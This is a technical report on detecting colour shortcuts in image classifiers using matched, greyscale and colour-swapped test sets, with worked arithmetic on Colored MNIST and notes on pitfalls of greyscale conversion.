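# Using greyscale and colour-swapped test sets to tell whether a model has learned shape or only colour

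## The colour shortcut and the two questions the tests ask

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scan of handwriting. It learns its rule from labelled training images. If colour and label go together in those images, the classifier can sort by colour and still score well, even though colour has nothing to do with what makes a digit a 3. A researcher can check for this without retraining the model by testing it on new images that are either greyscale, with no colour, or colour-swapped, with the wrong colour.

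Suppose a training set contains only handwritten 3s and 8s, with every 3 in red and every 8 in green. One model might classify the digits by whether their loops close on the left, and another by colour alone. Both would label every training image correctly, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

The second model has learned a colour shortcut, a rule that predicts the label from colour because the two went together in training, even though colour does not define the class. Standard training, known in the papers as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does nothing to prevent this. It only minimises the average error on the training set, and both models' rules bring that error to zero.

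Using colour is reasonable given the training data. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, imagine a set of 4s and 9s in which all the 4s are red and none of the 9s are. If a red scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 came from this set, it must be a badly written 4, because the set contains no red 9s. Colour is therefore good evidence within the set, but not once red 9s can appear.

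Researchers have not settled on one definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in current use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the image can break. The definition above is closest to the causal one. Its advantage is that anyone who knows how the images got their colours can apply it before running any test.

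### Why more of the same images will not help

The usual way to check a trained model is to test it on new images drawn in the same way as the training images. Here, that matched test set contains new 3s in red and new 8s in green. It can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training images, but not that it has learned a colour rule, because colour still identifies the digit in the new images.

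*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a plain three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work equally well on images drawn the same way. The network had learned location, but the researchers discovered this only when they broke the link between location and class and the network's accuracy fell to chance.

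Choosing a model by its accuracy on a matched test set can also mislead. Galstyan and colleagues coloured the digits 5, 6 and 9, giving each digit two colours of its own, and trained networks with a penalty meant to keep colour information out. The network with the best matched accuracy scored 100% on matched images, 79.77% on images in entirely new colours and 34.31% on images where the digits had exchanged colours. The network with the best accuracy on the new colours scored about 96% on all three.

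### Colored MNIST

The best-known version of the experiment comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues propose a training method for avoiding shortcuts. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and built a two-class task as follows.

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
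2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The outcome is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Pick a colour code that equals the final label, except in a fixed share of cases where it is the opposite. That share is 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The order of the steps matters. Because step 2 flips some labels, even a model that reads every digit correctly matches the final label only 75% of the time. Colour is assigned afterwards, based on the final label, and matches it on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other. The design therefore makes colour the better predictor in training. In the test set, colour matches the wrong label 90% of the time, while the relation between digits and labels stays the same.

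Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training sets together, ten times. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set.

The 17.1% accuracy is far more informative than 50%, which is what guessing would have scored. A model that scores 50% on two equally common classes may have learned nothing, or may have learned something that the test images don't contain. A model that is wrong 83% of the time on thousands of images is not guessing, because reversing its answers would make 83% of them correct. It must be using a feature whose relationship to the label is the opposite of what it was in training, and colour is the only feature the researchers reversed.

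The same paper includes a network that saw only grey images, in both training and testing. It scored 73.0% on the test set, close to the 75% limit, so the digits in these images are legible enough for a network of this kind to learn from. This score shows the accuracy that a model using shape well could reach. The colour-trained network's score on grey images comes from a different experiment.

The size of the failure depends partly on how researchers choose among training runs. When *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) reran the comparison, standard training scored 10.0% on the reversed colours if the researchers chose runs by accuracy on images like the training set, and 30.0% if they chose by accuracy on the reversed images. Both scores are well below 50%, so the interpretation still holds, but the selection rule alone changed the score by twenty points, which is a reason not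 to read much into the difference between 17.1% and, say, 20%.

Datasets called Colored MNIST also differ in how they are built. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) keeps the label flips and the reversal, with colour disagreeing with the label in 10% of training images and 90% of test images. The version in *Deephys* (2023) has ten classes, one colour per digit and no flipped labels, and one of its test sets assigns the same colours to different digits. In the *Deephys* training set, shape and colour both predict the label perfectly, as with the red 3s and green 8s, so a network that relies on colour is using one of two equally good cues. In the 2019 version, such a network is using the better cue, because colour predicts the training labels more accurately than shape does. Li and colleagues report that networks learn colour sooner than shape when both are equally predictive.

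### Capability and preference

The 17.1% doesn't show whether the network could recognise the digits at all. It may have learned nothing about shape, or it may recognise them tolerably well but have colour override shape whenever colour is present. Both kinds of network would make the same mistakes on the reversed images.

The tests measure two properties, capability and preference. Capability is what the model can recognise when only shape is informative. A greyscale test set measures this by using the same images with the colour removed. Preference is which cue decides the model's answer when shape and colour disagree. To measure it, a colour-swapped test set shows each class in a colour that training tied to another class. The matched test set, which keeps the training colours, is the baseline, since a model that fails on it has a problem other than relying on colour.

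For the red 3s and green 8s, here is how three kinds of model would label a new 3:

| Test set | The image | Uses colour only | Uses shape only | Can use both, but colour wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | red 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Greyscale | grey 3 | nothing to go on | 3 | 3 |
| Colour-swapped | green 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

No single row separates all three models. The greyscale and colour-swapped rows together do.

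Li and colleagues measure preference with a "shortcut bias", which they calculate from pairs of images. For pairs with the same shape class but different colours, S<sub>c</sub> is the rate at which the model gives both images the same answer, minus the rate at which their true labels match. S<sub>d</sub> is the same difference for pairs with the same colour but different shape classes. The bias is (S<sub>d</sub> − S<sub>c</sub>)/2. For the 3s and 8s, a model that uses only colour never gives matching answers on the first kind of pair, where the labels always match, so S<sub>c</sub> = −1. It always gives matching answers on the second kind, where the labels never match, so S<sub>d</sub> = 1, and the bias is 1. A model that uses only shape gets 0. The model in the last column of the table also gets 1, the same as the model that cannot recognise shape, so the bias is a good measure of preference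 but gives no information about capability.

The same distinction arises in research on shape and texture in photographs. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin, and record which object the network identifies. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that this shows which cue the network follows when the two conflict, and that a network that follows texture may still hold shape information internally. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, go further and argue for replacing these conflict tests with tests that remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. They reason that, in a conflict, a network may follow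 a cue because it is more salient rather than more predictive.

Both of those papers use "reliance" to mean the accuracy a model loses when a cue is removed. This is closely related to capability but not the same, since a model that falls from 99% to 80% on greyscale images relies on colour but could still be good at recognising shape. Jiang and colleagues also criticise the earlier work because accuracy may fall either when the model depended on the cue or when the alteration damaged the rest of the picture. On their photographs, greyscale conversion left four standard measures of texture and edge structure within 1% of their original values. This suggests that it does little other damage to photographs, but the result does not automatically carry over to every coloured dataset.

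Dropping the conflict test seems to me to throw away half the evidence, at least about colour. Greyscale images alone cannot separate the second model in the table from the third, which is the one that will mislabel a green 3.

### Where the three-way comparison comes from

Psychologists set cues against each other long before there were neural networks to test. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, asked 100 students to name the colours of 100 solid squares, which took them 63.3 seconds on average. They took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 words that each spelled a colour different from the ink. In a separate experiment, students read such words aloud, ignoring the ink, and were only 2.3 seconds slower than with black print, a difference too small to be reliable.

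The squares show that the students can name colours. The conflicting words show that reading interferes with naming the ink colour when the two disagree, and the other experiment shows that colour hardly interferes with reading. Later accounts often add a condition in which word and ink match, but *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991) notes that Stroop never used one.

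The version with objects is closer to the image tests. Tanaka and Presnell (1999), in *Color diagnosticity in object recognition*, compared objects that have a strongly typical colour, such as bananas and fire engines, with objects that don't, such as lamps and chairs. Students saw a name, then a picture, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. They took 612 milliseconds for objects with a typical colour when the colour was normal, 667 when the picture was grey and 718 when the colour was wrong. The differences for the other objects were not reliable. An earlier study with pictures of fruit had found no effect of colour, and Tanaka and Presnell suggest that its range of objects was too narrow.

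They also worried that students might use something like a colour shortcut. In one of their tasks the students saw two names before the picture, say "banana" and "cucumber", and could have adopted the rule "if yellow, then banana" without looking at the shape. So they ran a naming experiment in which nobody could predict the next picture, and colour still helped. That experiment compared only normal colour with grey. Therriault, Yaxley and Zwaan (2009) made the full three-way comparison in a naming task in *The role of color diagnosticity in object recognition and representation*. They found the same order, with times of 891 milliseconds for normal colours, 923 for grey and 986 for wrong ones.

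Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, applied this design to image networks. They trained networks on photographs in normal colours and tested them on normal, grey and wrongly coloured versions. Networks trained in the ordinary way were most accurate on the normal images, less accurate on the grey ones and least accurate on the wrongly coloured ones, the same order as in humans.

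The parallel is limited because people in these experiments nearly always got the object right, and the wrong colour only slowed them by about a tenth of a second. A network takes the same time over every image, so any effect of the wrong colour has to show up as errors. Tanaka and Presnell also chose colours that belonged to none of their objects, such as blue for a banana, so the colour did not suggest a rival answer. A colour-swapped test set is closer to Stroop's test, in which the word "red" printed in blue suggests the wrong answer "red". A green 3 has the colour of the 8s, so a model that answers "8" has used the colour, whereas an error on a blue 3 might only reflect confusion.

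## Making the greyscale and recoloured test sets

All the test sets should start from the same held-out images, meaning images the model did not see in training. The steps are:

1. Set aside the held-out images and keep the uncoloured originals if they exist.
2. For each image, record the class of the shape, the label, and the class that training tied to the colour.
3. Make a matched, a greyscale and a colour-swapped version of each image, keeping the size, crop and position the same.
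4. Run the trained model on every version and save its answer to each image.

Using the same images lets a researcher compare the answers pair by pair. If a model labels a red 3 correctly and the grey version of that 3 incorrectly, the handwriting can't explain the difference. Separate samples would add noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its scores on two separate samples of 1,000 images will differ by at least two percentage points about a quarter of the time.

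The model has to stay unchanged after training, so it can't be retrained on grey images or tested in training mode. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using averages. In training mode, these layers calculate the averages from the incoming images, so they would partly adapt to the grey ones. In evaluation mode, they use the averages stored during training.

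The records in step 2 are needed because shape and label can differ. In the Colored MNIST test set of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour disagrees with the label on 90% of images, but because some labels are flipped, it disagrees with the digit's own class on only 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. On the other 30%, colour matches the digit's class, so those images can't show which cue the model prefers. The researcher can make a clean test of preference by ignoring the flipped labels and giving every digit the colour of the other class.

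### Greyscale conversion and the brightness leak

OpenCV's *Color conversions*, part of the manual for a widely used image-processing library, gives the usual formula for turning a coloured pixel into a grey one:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values, from 0 to 255, and Y is its grey level. Green has the largest weight because people see it as the brightest of the three. A model trained on colour images needs three input channels, so the software copies Y into all three. The greyscale function in PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, can return one channel or three identical ones.

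The greyscale formula removes hue, but the original colours can still differ in brightness. Pure red (255, 0, 0) becomes a grey level of 76, and pure green (0, 255, 0) becomes 150. If every 3 was red and every 8 was green, the grey 3s will be darker than the grey 8s, and brightness will still identify the class.

This leak can raise or lower a score. Suppose two models have each learned a colour rule that classifies every training image correctly. The first answers "8" whenever the strokes have a green value above 127. In the grey images, the 3s have a value of 76 in every channel and the 8s have 150, so this model gets every digit right without using shape. The second answers "3" whenever the red value is above 127, and it gets every grey digit wrong because only the 8s are now above the threshold.

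A leak also spoils any estimate of the ceiling (the accuracy that a model using shape well could reach) that comes from training a separate network on the grey images. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023), in *How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, show how well a network can learn from grey level alone. Each of their images contains one plain circle among small squares of noise, and the circle's grey level determines which of three classes it belongs to. They deliberately made the rule awkward, with one class covering the levels 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. Their larger network scored 98.2%. It still scored 97.6% when they trained and tested it on images with the pixels shuffled, which left no circle. Telling a grey level of 76 from one of 150 is much easier than learning their rule.

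### Ways to remove the leak

The best remedy for coloured digits is to go back to the original MNIST images. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) uses a test set of this kind, in which colour goes with the digit in training and every test digit is white. Photographs have no uncoloured original, so they need some kind of conversion, and the choice of conversion affects how much of the old colour survives:

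| Method | Grey level of a pure red stroke | Grey level of a pure green stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 76 | 150 |
| Weights 0.2125, 0.7154, 0.0721 | 54 | 182 |
| Plain average of the three channels | 85 | 85 |
| Saturation set to zero | 255 | 255 |
| Original uncoloured digit | 255 | 255 |

The weights in the second row come from *Immiscible Color Flows in Optimal Transport Networks for Image Classification* (2022). They widen the gap between red and green from 74 levels to 128, so a description of a greyscale test set should state the weights.

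The plain average gives pure red and pure green the same grey only because each fills one channel. Yellow fills two and would come out at 170. In *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, De and Pedersen altered photographs in several ways, including setting saturation to zero, which replaces a pixel's three values with the highest of them. That makes pure red and pure green equally bright, but it turns bright yellow into white, so a lemon on a white plate could lose its outline.

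Before training the model, a researcher can choose colours that the usual formula converts to the same grey. Pure red and a darker green (0, 130, 0) both give 76. They match only under that formula, since the other set of weights gives them 54 and 93. The formula uses gamma-corrected values, as oneAPI's *RGB/RGBA to Grayscale Color Conversion* points out, so the stored numbers are not proportional to the amount of light. Two colours with the same grey value may therefore not look equally bright to a person, but this matters little for a network, which receives only the stored numbers.

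Another remedy is to paint every object the same fixed grey. For a digit on a black background, the researcher can rescale each image so that its brightest pixel has a chosen value, which keeps the soft edges of the strokes. Doing this to an object in a photograph would require an outline of the object and would erase its shading and markings, which help show its shape.

Histogram equalisation is easier to apply to photographs. It reassigns the grey levels in each image so that they spread more evenly from black to white. The result depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness, so a red digit and a green copy of it come out the same apart from rounding. However, equalisation also changes the contrast. The faint pixels at the edge of a stroke may become much brighter, producing digits unlike any the model was trained on.

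Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested equalisation on photographs of 708 kinds of object, each with a typical colour. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a frozen model's internal activations, to predict that typical colour. For the medium-small version of the image model DINOv2, the probe scored 77.0% on colour images, 48.6% on grey ones and 43.8% on grey ones after equalisation. Equalisation also lowered the score by about four or five points in the other three sizes. Some of that loss probably comes from removing brightness cues, though the change in contrast may also have made the objects harder to recognise. The remaining 43.8% does not necessarily come from brightness cues that survived equalisation, because a model that recognises a banana may also represent that bananas are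 usually yellow.

### When colour is a choice of channel

The usual code for Colored MNIST stores each image as two channels, with the digit in one and only zeros in the other. The "colour" is which channel holds the digit. The luminance formula makes no sense here, because it describes how bright red, green and blue look to people.

To make a grey version for a network trained on such images, a researcher can put the full digit into both channels or put half its brightness into each. Neither version favours one colour. The full version doubles the total input compared with training, while the half version keeps the total the same but makes each channel dimmer than in training. Running both is useful because a large difference in scores means the network is reacting to the brightness of the strokes as well as their shape.

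A network trained on grey digits from the start avoids this problem, because it can take the sum of the two channels as its only input. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) includes such a network, which scored 72.6% on the test set, though this is only an estimate of the ceiling.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes a version with three channels, in which the digit fills the first or the second and the third is always empty. Ordinary greyscale conversion fills the third channel too. If that channel was zero in every training image, the data never adjusted the weights attached to it, which still reflect their random starting values. With a grey image, those weights affect the output for the first time, and the network may fail as a result. Putting the digit into each of the first two channels at half intensity and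 leaving the third empty avoids this. The result looks dark yellow, which is halfway between the two training colours.

### Kinds of recolouring

Researchers use at least five kinds of recolouring, and the results are not interchangeable. For the red 3s and green 8s on a black background, they give:

| Recolouring | A red 3 becomes | A green 8 becomes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed swap | green | red | nothing except the pairing of shape and colour |
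| Random colours | red or green | red or green | half the images keep their training colour |
| Unseen colour, such as blue | blue | blue | the colour is unfamiliar |
| Channel rotation | blue | red | the 3s get a new colour, the 8s a familiar one |
| Negative | cyan on white | magenta on white | light and dark are reversed |

A fixed colour swap is the cleanest test of whether a model relies more on shape or colour. With ten digits, the simplest way to give every class a different colour from its own is to shift the colours by one place, so that the 0s get the colour of the 1s, the 1s get the colour of the 2s, and so on, with the 9s getting the colour of the 0s. The swap introduces no new shapes or colours, and if the classes are equally common, each colour appears as often as before.

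With a single shift, each digit appears in only one wrong colour. If the 3s get the colour of the 8s, a model that answers "8" may have followed the colour or misread the shape, since the two digits look alike. Using all nine possible shifts puts every digit in the colour of every other digit. It also shows whether the result depends on the particular colour, as it did in one experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

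Assigning colours at random removes the link between colour and class without creating a misleading one. However, 1/K of the images, where K is the number of classes, get their training colour by chance. That is a tenth of the images for ten digits and half for two. The researcher should therefore report results for these matched images separately from results for the swapped ones. Using each colour equally often within each class is better than drawing colours freely, because a free draw can leave a small link between colour and class by accident.

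A test set in colours that never appeared in training shows whether the model can cope with unfamiliar colours. A low score on it is not evidence of a colour shortcut. Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, trained a network only on green digits, so colour could not have helped it tell the digits apart. It scored 99% on new green digits but 40% on a mixture of red, green and blue ones. A third of that mixture was green, which accounts for about 33 of the 40 points, so the network must have scored only about 10% on the red and blue digits, which is chance for ten classes. It scored 21% when each image had three horizontal bands in different colours.

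A second network, trained on digits in all three colours with no link between colour and class, scored 99% on the mixture and 97% on the bands. When the green-only network normalised its internal signals with layer normalisation, a common alternative to batch normalisation, its scores rose to 56% on the mixture and 47% on the bands. The failure therefore came partly from how the network processed unfamiliar input. One of the networks trained by Galstyan and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, doing far better on new colours than on exchanged ones.

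Channel rotation is convenient for photographs because it doesn't need an outline of the object. Singh and colleagues moved the green values into the red channel, the blue values into the green channel and the red values into the blue channel. A red strawberry turns blue, and its edges stay where they were. White, grey and black pixels don't change because their three values are equal, so a photograph of a polar bear on snow would look almost the same. The researcher also can't choose the new colours. Rotation would turn the red 3s blue, a colour the model hasn't seen, and the green 8s red, the colour it saw on 3s, so the average would mix two different results.

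A negative replaces every value v with 255 − v. This changes the colours but also makes light areas dark and dark areas light, even in a greyscale image. A model that fails on negatives may depend on digits being lighter than their background, so the failure is only weak evidence that it relies on colour.

The method used to remove colour can greatly affect a model's score. De and Pedersen altered 49,101 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and tested networks that other researchers had already trained. ResNet, a standard network, scored 78.3% on the originals, 67.4% with saturation set to zero, and only 18.6% with the red and green channels set to zero. The networks classified many of the resulting blue pictures as jellyfish or other underwater objects, or as night scenes. Setting the hue to zero, which gives everything a reddish tinge, moved their answers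 towards classes such as pomegranate and red wine. Both the blue and the reddish pictures still contain a colour that influences the answer, so they are no substitute for greyscale images.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

Singh and colleagues chose channel rotation over negatives partly because it changes the pixel values less. Their measure starts with a histogram of each channel, which gives the share of pixels at each intensity. They compare the histogram before the change, P, with the histogram after it, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

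JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

M is the average of the two histograms. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all intensities, which measures how far P is from M. The divergence is 0 if the histograms are identical. If they don't overlap at all, it reaches its maximum of 1 with base-2 logarithms, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Singh and colleagues averaged it over the three channels and then over all the training images.

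On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the distance from the originals was 0.06 for greyscale, 0.1 for rotated channels and 0.3 for negatives. The order was the same on all six datasets, where the distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for greyscale, 0.07 to 0.15 for rotated channels and 0.27 to 0.34 for negatives.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the smaller distance may explain why networks did better on greyscale images than on rotated ones. If so, misleading colours don't explain the whole gap between the two scores, because the rotated images are also less like the training images in general.

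A small distance does not prove that the shapes have survived, because a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph would give a distance of 0 and destroy every shape in it. The measure also compares each image with its own original, so the distance would be above 0 when a red 3 turns green, even if the swapped test set as a whole contains exactly the same colours as the matched one.

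### Checks before running the model

Simple mistakes in preparing images can make a model appear to rely on colour. Some software stores pixel values from 0 to 255 and some from 0 to 1, and a model trained on the smaller range will probably fail on images in the larger one, whatever cue it uses. Many models also need normalised input, made by subtracting each channel's average and dividing by its spread. The averages and spreads must be those used in the model's training. The conversion to grey must come before normalisation, because the luminance formula applies to ordinary pixel values. Normalising the grey images with their own averages would change their brightness and contrast without making the same change to the matched images.

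Each class should have the same number of images in every version. If the researcher drops an image from one test set because it came out badly, its counterparts have to be dropped from the others. When colours are assigned at random, a table of class against colour should have roughly equal counts in every cell.

People should look at a sample of the images and try to name what they see. A red digit on a black background is dim but legible in grey. A pure red digit on a green background with RGB values (0, 130, 0) disappears because both colours turn into the same grey, leaving no shape for any model to use.

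To check for a brightness leak, one can train a simple classifier on each image's mean brightness alone and test it on other images from the same set. Its accuracy will be above chance even if nothing has leaked, because a 1 uses less ink than an 8, so the baseline is the same classifier's accuracy on the original uncoloured digits. If accuracy is clearly higher on the converted images, they still carry information about colour.

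Chen and colleagues used a more demanding check. They took photographs of objects in unusual colours, converted them to grey, equalised them, and trained a probe to recover the colour each object had in the photograph. The probe did little better than always guessing the most common colour. The objects had to be recoloured beforehand so that the probe couldn't infer their colour from what they were. If every 3 in a set of coloured digits were red, for example, a probe could "recover" red by recognising the 3, so this check needs digits with random colours.

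A classifier given only each image's mean colour can be used to check the recoloured sets. On random colours, it should do no better than one given only the amount of ink. On a fixed swap, a newly trained mean-colour classifier would score 100%, because each class still has its own colour. The old training rule, "red means 3 and green means 8", is a better check there because it should get every image wrong. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports that a hard-coded colour rule for Colored MNIST scored 85.0% on the training images and 10.1% on the test images, close to the 85% and 10% expected from how the images were coloured. A large difference from the expected figures would suggest a mistake in the colouring.

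## What each strategy would score, and how to read the pattern

A score of 12% on a colour-swapped test set means little until the researcher knows what a model using only colour, or only shape, would score. Those scores depend on how the images were coloured, so the researcher can calculate them before running the model. Doing so makes it harder to explain away an awkward result.

### Predicted scores for K classes

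Suppose a dataset has K equally common classes and each class has its own colour in training. Let s be the accuracy a model reaches when it goes by shape. The predicted scores are:

| Test set | Colour only | Shape only | Can use both, but colour wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 100% | s | 100% |
| Greyscale | 1/K | s | s |
| Random-colour | 1/K | s | 1/K |
| Colour-swapped | 0% | s | 0% |

The colour-only rule gets a randomly coloured image right only when the image has the colour its class had in training, which is 1/K of the time. On a complete swap, no image has that colour, so the rule gets every image wrong. On greyscale images without a brightness leak, the rule can't tell the classes apart, and if it gives every image the same answer, it will be right for one class out of K. The shape-only column assumes that the new colours don't make the shapes harder to see.

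Guessing also scores 1/K on random colours, so a random-colour test set can't distinguish a colour rule from guessing. A colour-swapped set can, because guessing still scores 1/K and the colour rule scores 0. But this gap shrinks as the number of classes grows, from 50 percentage points for two classes to 10 for ten and 0.1 for 1,000. With many classes, accuracy alone barely separates the two, so the researcher has to look at which wrong answers the model gave.

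Most trained models fall somewhere between these strategies. If a model gives the shape's class on a share m of matched images and a share q of mismatched ones, its accuracy on random colours is m/K + (1 − 1/K)q. For ten digits with m = 100% and q = 20%, accuracy is 28% on random colours and 20% on a complete swap.

The expected scores often need adjusting for real datasets. If colour matches the class on only a share p of the training images, the colour-only rule scores p on the matched set instead of 100%. If some classes are more common than others, always answering with the most common class scores above 1/K. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests built from digits with controlled shape, hue, texture and other properties. It averages accuracy over classes, so a constant answer scores 1/K.

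### Colored MNIST in full

Colored MNIST needs more arithmetic because neither cue matches the label every time. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits: whether the digit is in the lower or upper half of the range, and whether it is red or green. The digit matches the final label on 75% of images. Colour matches it on 85% of the two training sets combined and on 10% of the test set. Multiplying these rates gives four kinds of image:

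| Which cues match the label | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

A colour-only rule is right in the first two rows, so it scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. A shape-only rule is right in the first and third rows, so it scores 75% in both.

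Combining the cues doesn't raise the training score above 85%. In training, colour is right and the digit wrong on 21.25% of images, while the digit is right and colour wrong on 11.25%, so the best policy is to follow colour whenever they disagree. Kamath and colleagues also calculate the best graded prediction on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.89 when both cues indicate the label 1, and 0.31 when colour indicates 1 but the digit indicates the other label. These values correspond to probabilities of 94% and 65% that the label is 1, so a conflicting digit lowers confidence in the colour-based prediction but never changes it.

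A rule can therefore take full account of shape and still score 10% on the reversed colours. Whether such a rule counts as biased depends on the definition. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) measures shortcut bias by how far a model's reliance on each feature departs from that of the best classifier for the training data. By that measure, a network that always answers with the colour's label in Colored MNIST has no bias, even though it has learned a colour shortcut as this report uses the term.

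The four rows can also turn a test score into an estimate of how often a network followed shape. Suppose it follows the digit on a share q of the images where the two cues conflict, and follows colour on the rest. It gets all of the first row right and none of the last, so its test accuracy is:

0.075 + 0.025(1 − q) + 0.675q = 0.10 + 0.65q

The 17.1% reported by Arjovsky and colleagues gives q = 0.071/0.65, or about 0.11. On this reading, their network followed the digit in about one in nine conflicts. The 10.0% and 30.0% from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* correspond to q = 0 and q = 0.31.

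This estimate is rough, because another kind of network could get the same score. A network that guessed on a share r of images and followed colour on the rest would score 0.10 + 0.40r, which is also 17.1% when r is about 0.18. The two networks would differ on images where digit and colour point to the same label, whether or not that label is correct. A network that mixes the two cues always gives that label, while one that guesses on 18% of images gives the other label on about 9% of these images.

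### Checking the predictions against a change of training set

The same arithmetic predicts when standard training should produce a shape rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* has three versions of Colored MNIST, in which colour matches the label on 90%, 80% and 10% of images. The experiment holds out each version in turn and trains on the other two:

| Colour matches label in training | Combined | Held-out version | Best rule for training | Predicted score | Actual score |
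|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 45% | 90% | shape | 75% | 72.7% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 80% | shape | 75% | 73.2% |
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 10% | colour | 10% | 10.0% |

In the first two rows, colour barely predicts the label once the training sets are combined, and the networks score close to the limit for shape. In the third, colour predicts the label better than shape does during training, and the networks score what a colour-only rule would. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports nearly the same three scores for standard training (71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%). All three rows use the same digits, so the 10.0% can't be explained by networks of this kind being unable to learn them.

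### Why training accuracy can exceed the best rule

The best rule based on digit and colour gets 85% of the training images right, but the network trained by Arjovsky and colleagues got 87.4%. Over tens of thousands of images, a gap of 2.4 points is too large to be chance. The network must have memorised some labels, using quirks of individual images to get them right even when both digit and colour suggested the wrong answer.

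Longer training or a larger network can take this much further. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes three-layer networks that reached zero training error on a version of Colored MNIST with flipped labels. In *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021), standard training reached a training accuracy close to 100% and the lowest test accuracy of the methods compared. The labels were flipped at random, so the networks did not reach these training accuracies by finding a better rule.

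A model can memorise the labels of its training images, so the predictions for the matched set apply only to images it hasn't seen. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives an example with the digits 0 and 1, where colour matches the label on 90% of training images and the digit matches it on 75%. A model trained in the standard way scored 90% on held-out matched images and 10% on reversed ones, the same scores as a colour-only rule.

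Label noise can also make a model more likely to learn colour instead of shape. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse linear classifiers with enough weights to memorise every exception to their rule. Suppose colour matches the true class on 85% of images. Without noise, a shape rule has no exceptions to memorise and a colour rule has 15%. If a quarter of the labels then flip at random, the shape rule has 25% and the colour rule 32.5%, so shape's advantage halves to 7.5 points. If the colour rule is simpler, it may now be easier to fit overall. In Colored MNIST, the colours depend on the label after the flip, so the colour rule has fewer exceptions than the shape rule, 15% against 25%.

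### The ceiling and the reference model

A low score on greyscale images might mean that the model can't recognise the shapes, or that no model could do much better on those images. Comparing the model's score with the best possible score distinguishes these cases. For Colored MNIST, the best possible score can't be above 75%, and a real network may not reach that if some digits are badly written or the training set is too small.

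The usual way to estimate how well a network can classify the digits by shape alone is to train a second network of the same design on images without colour, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. Their network scored 73.0%, which understates how well it classified the digits because a quarter of the labels were flipped. A network that puts a share a of the digits in the correct half scores 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a), or 0.25 + 0.5a. A score of 73.0% therefore means a = 96%, and a score of 60% would mean a = 70%. Scoring the answers against the digit's own class avoids this conversion.

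The reference network is easy to confuse with the greyscale test of a colour-trained network. They are different experiments:

| Trained on | Tested on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | Greyscale images | How well a network of this kind can learn the shapes |
| Coloured images | Greyscale images | How well this particular network recognises the shapes without colour |

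The 73.0% belongs in the first row, and the paper's results table has no score for the second. The gap between the two rows shows how much of the available shape information the colour-trained network failed to use.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known example of the second row. Four networks trained on colour photographs recognised greyscale versions of 160 pictures of objects about as well as the originals. The test used only pictures that all four networks classified correctly in colour, so the baseline was near 100% and any loss was easy to see.

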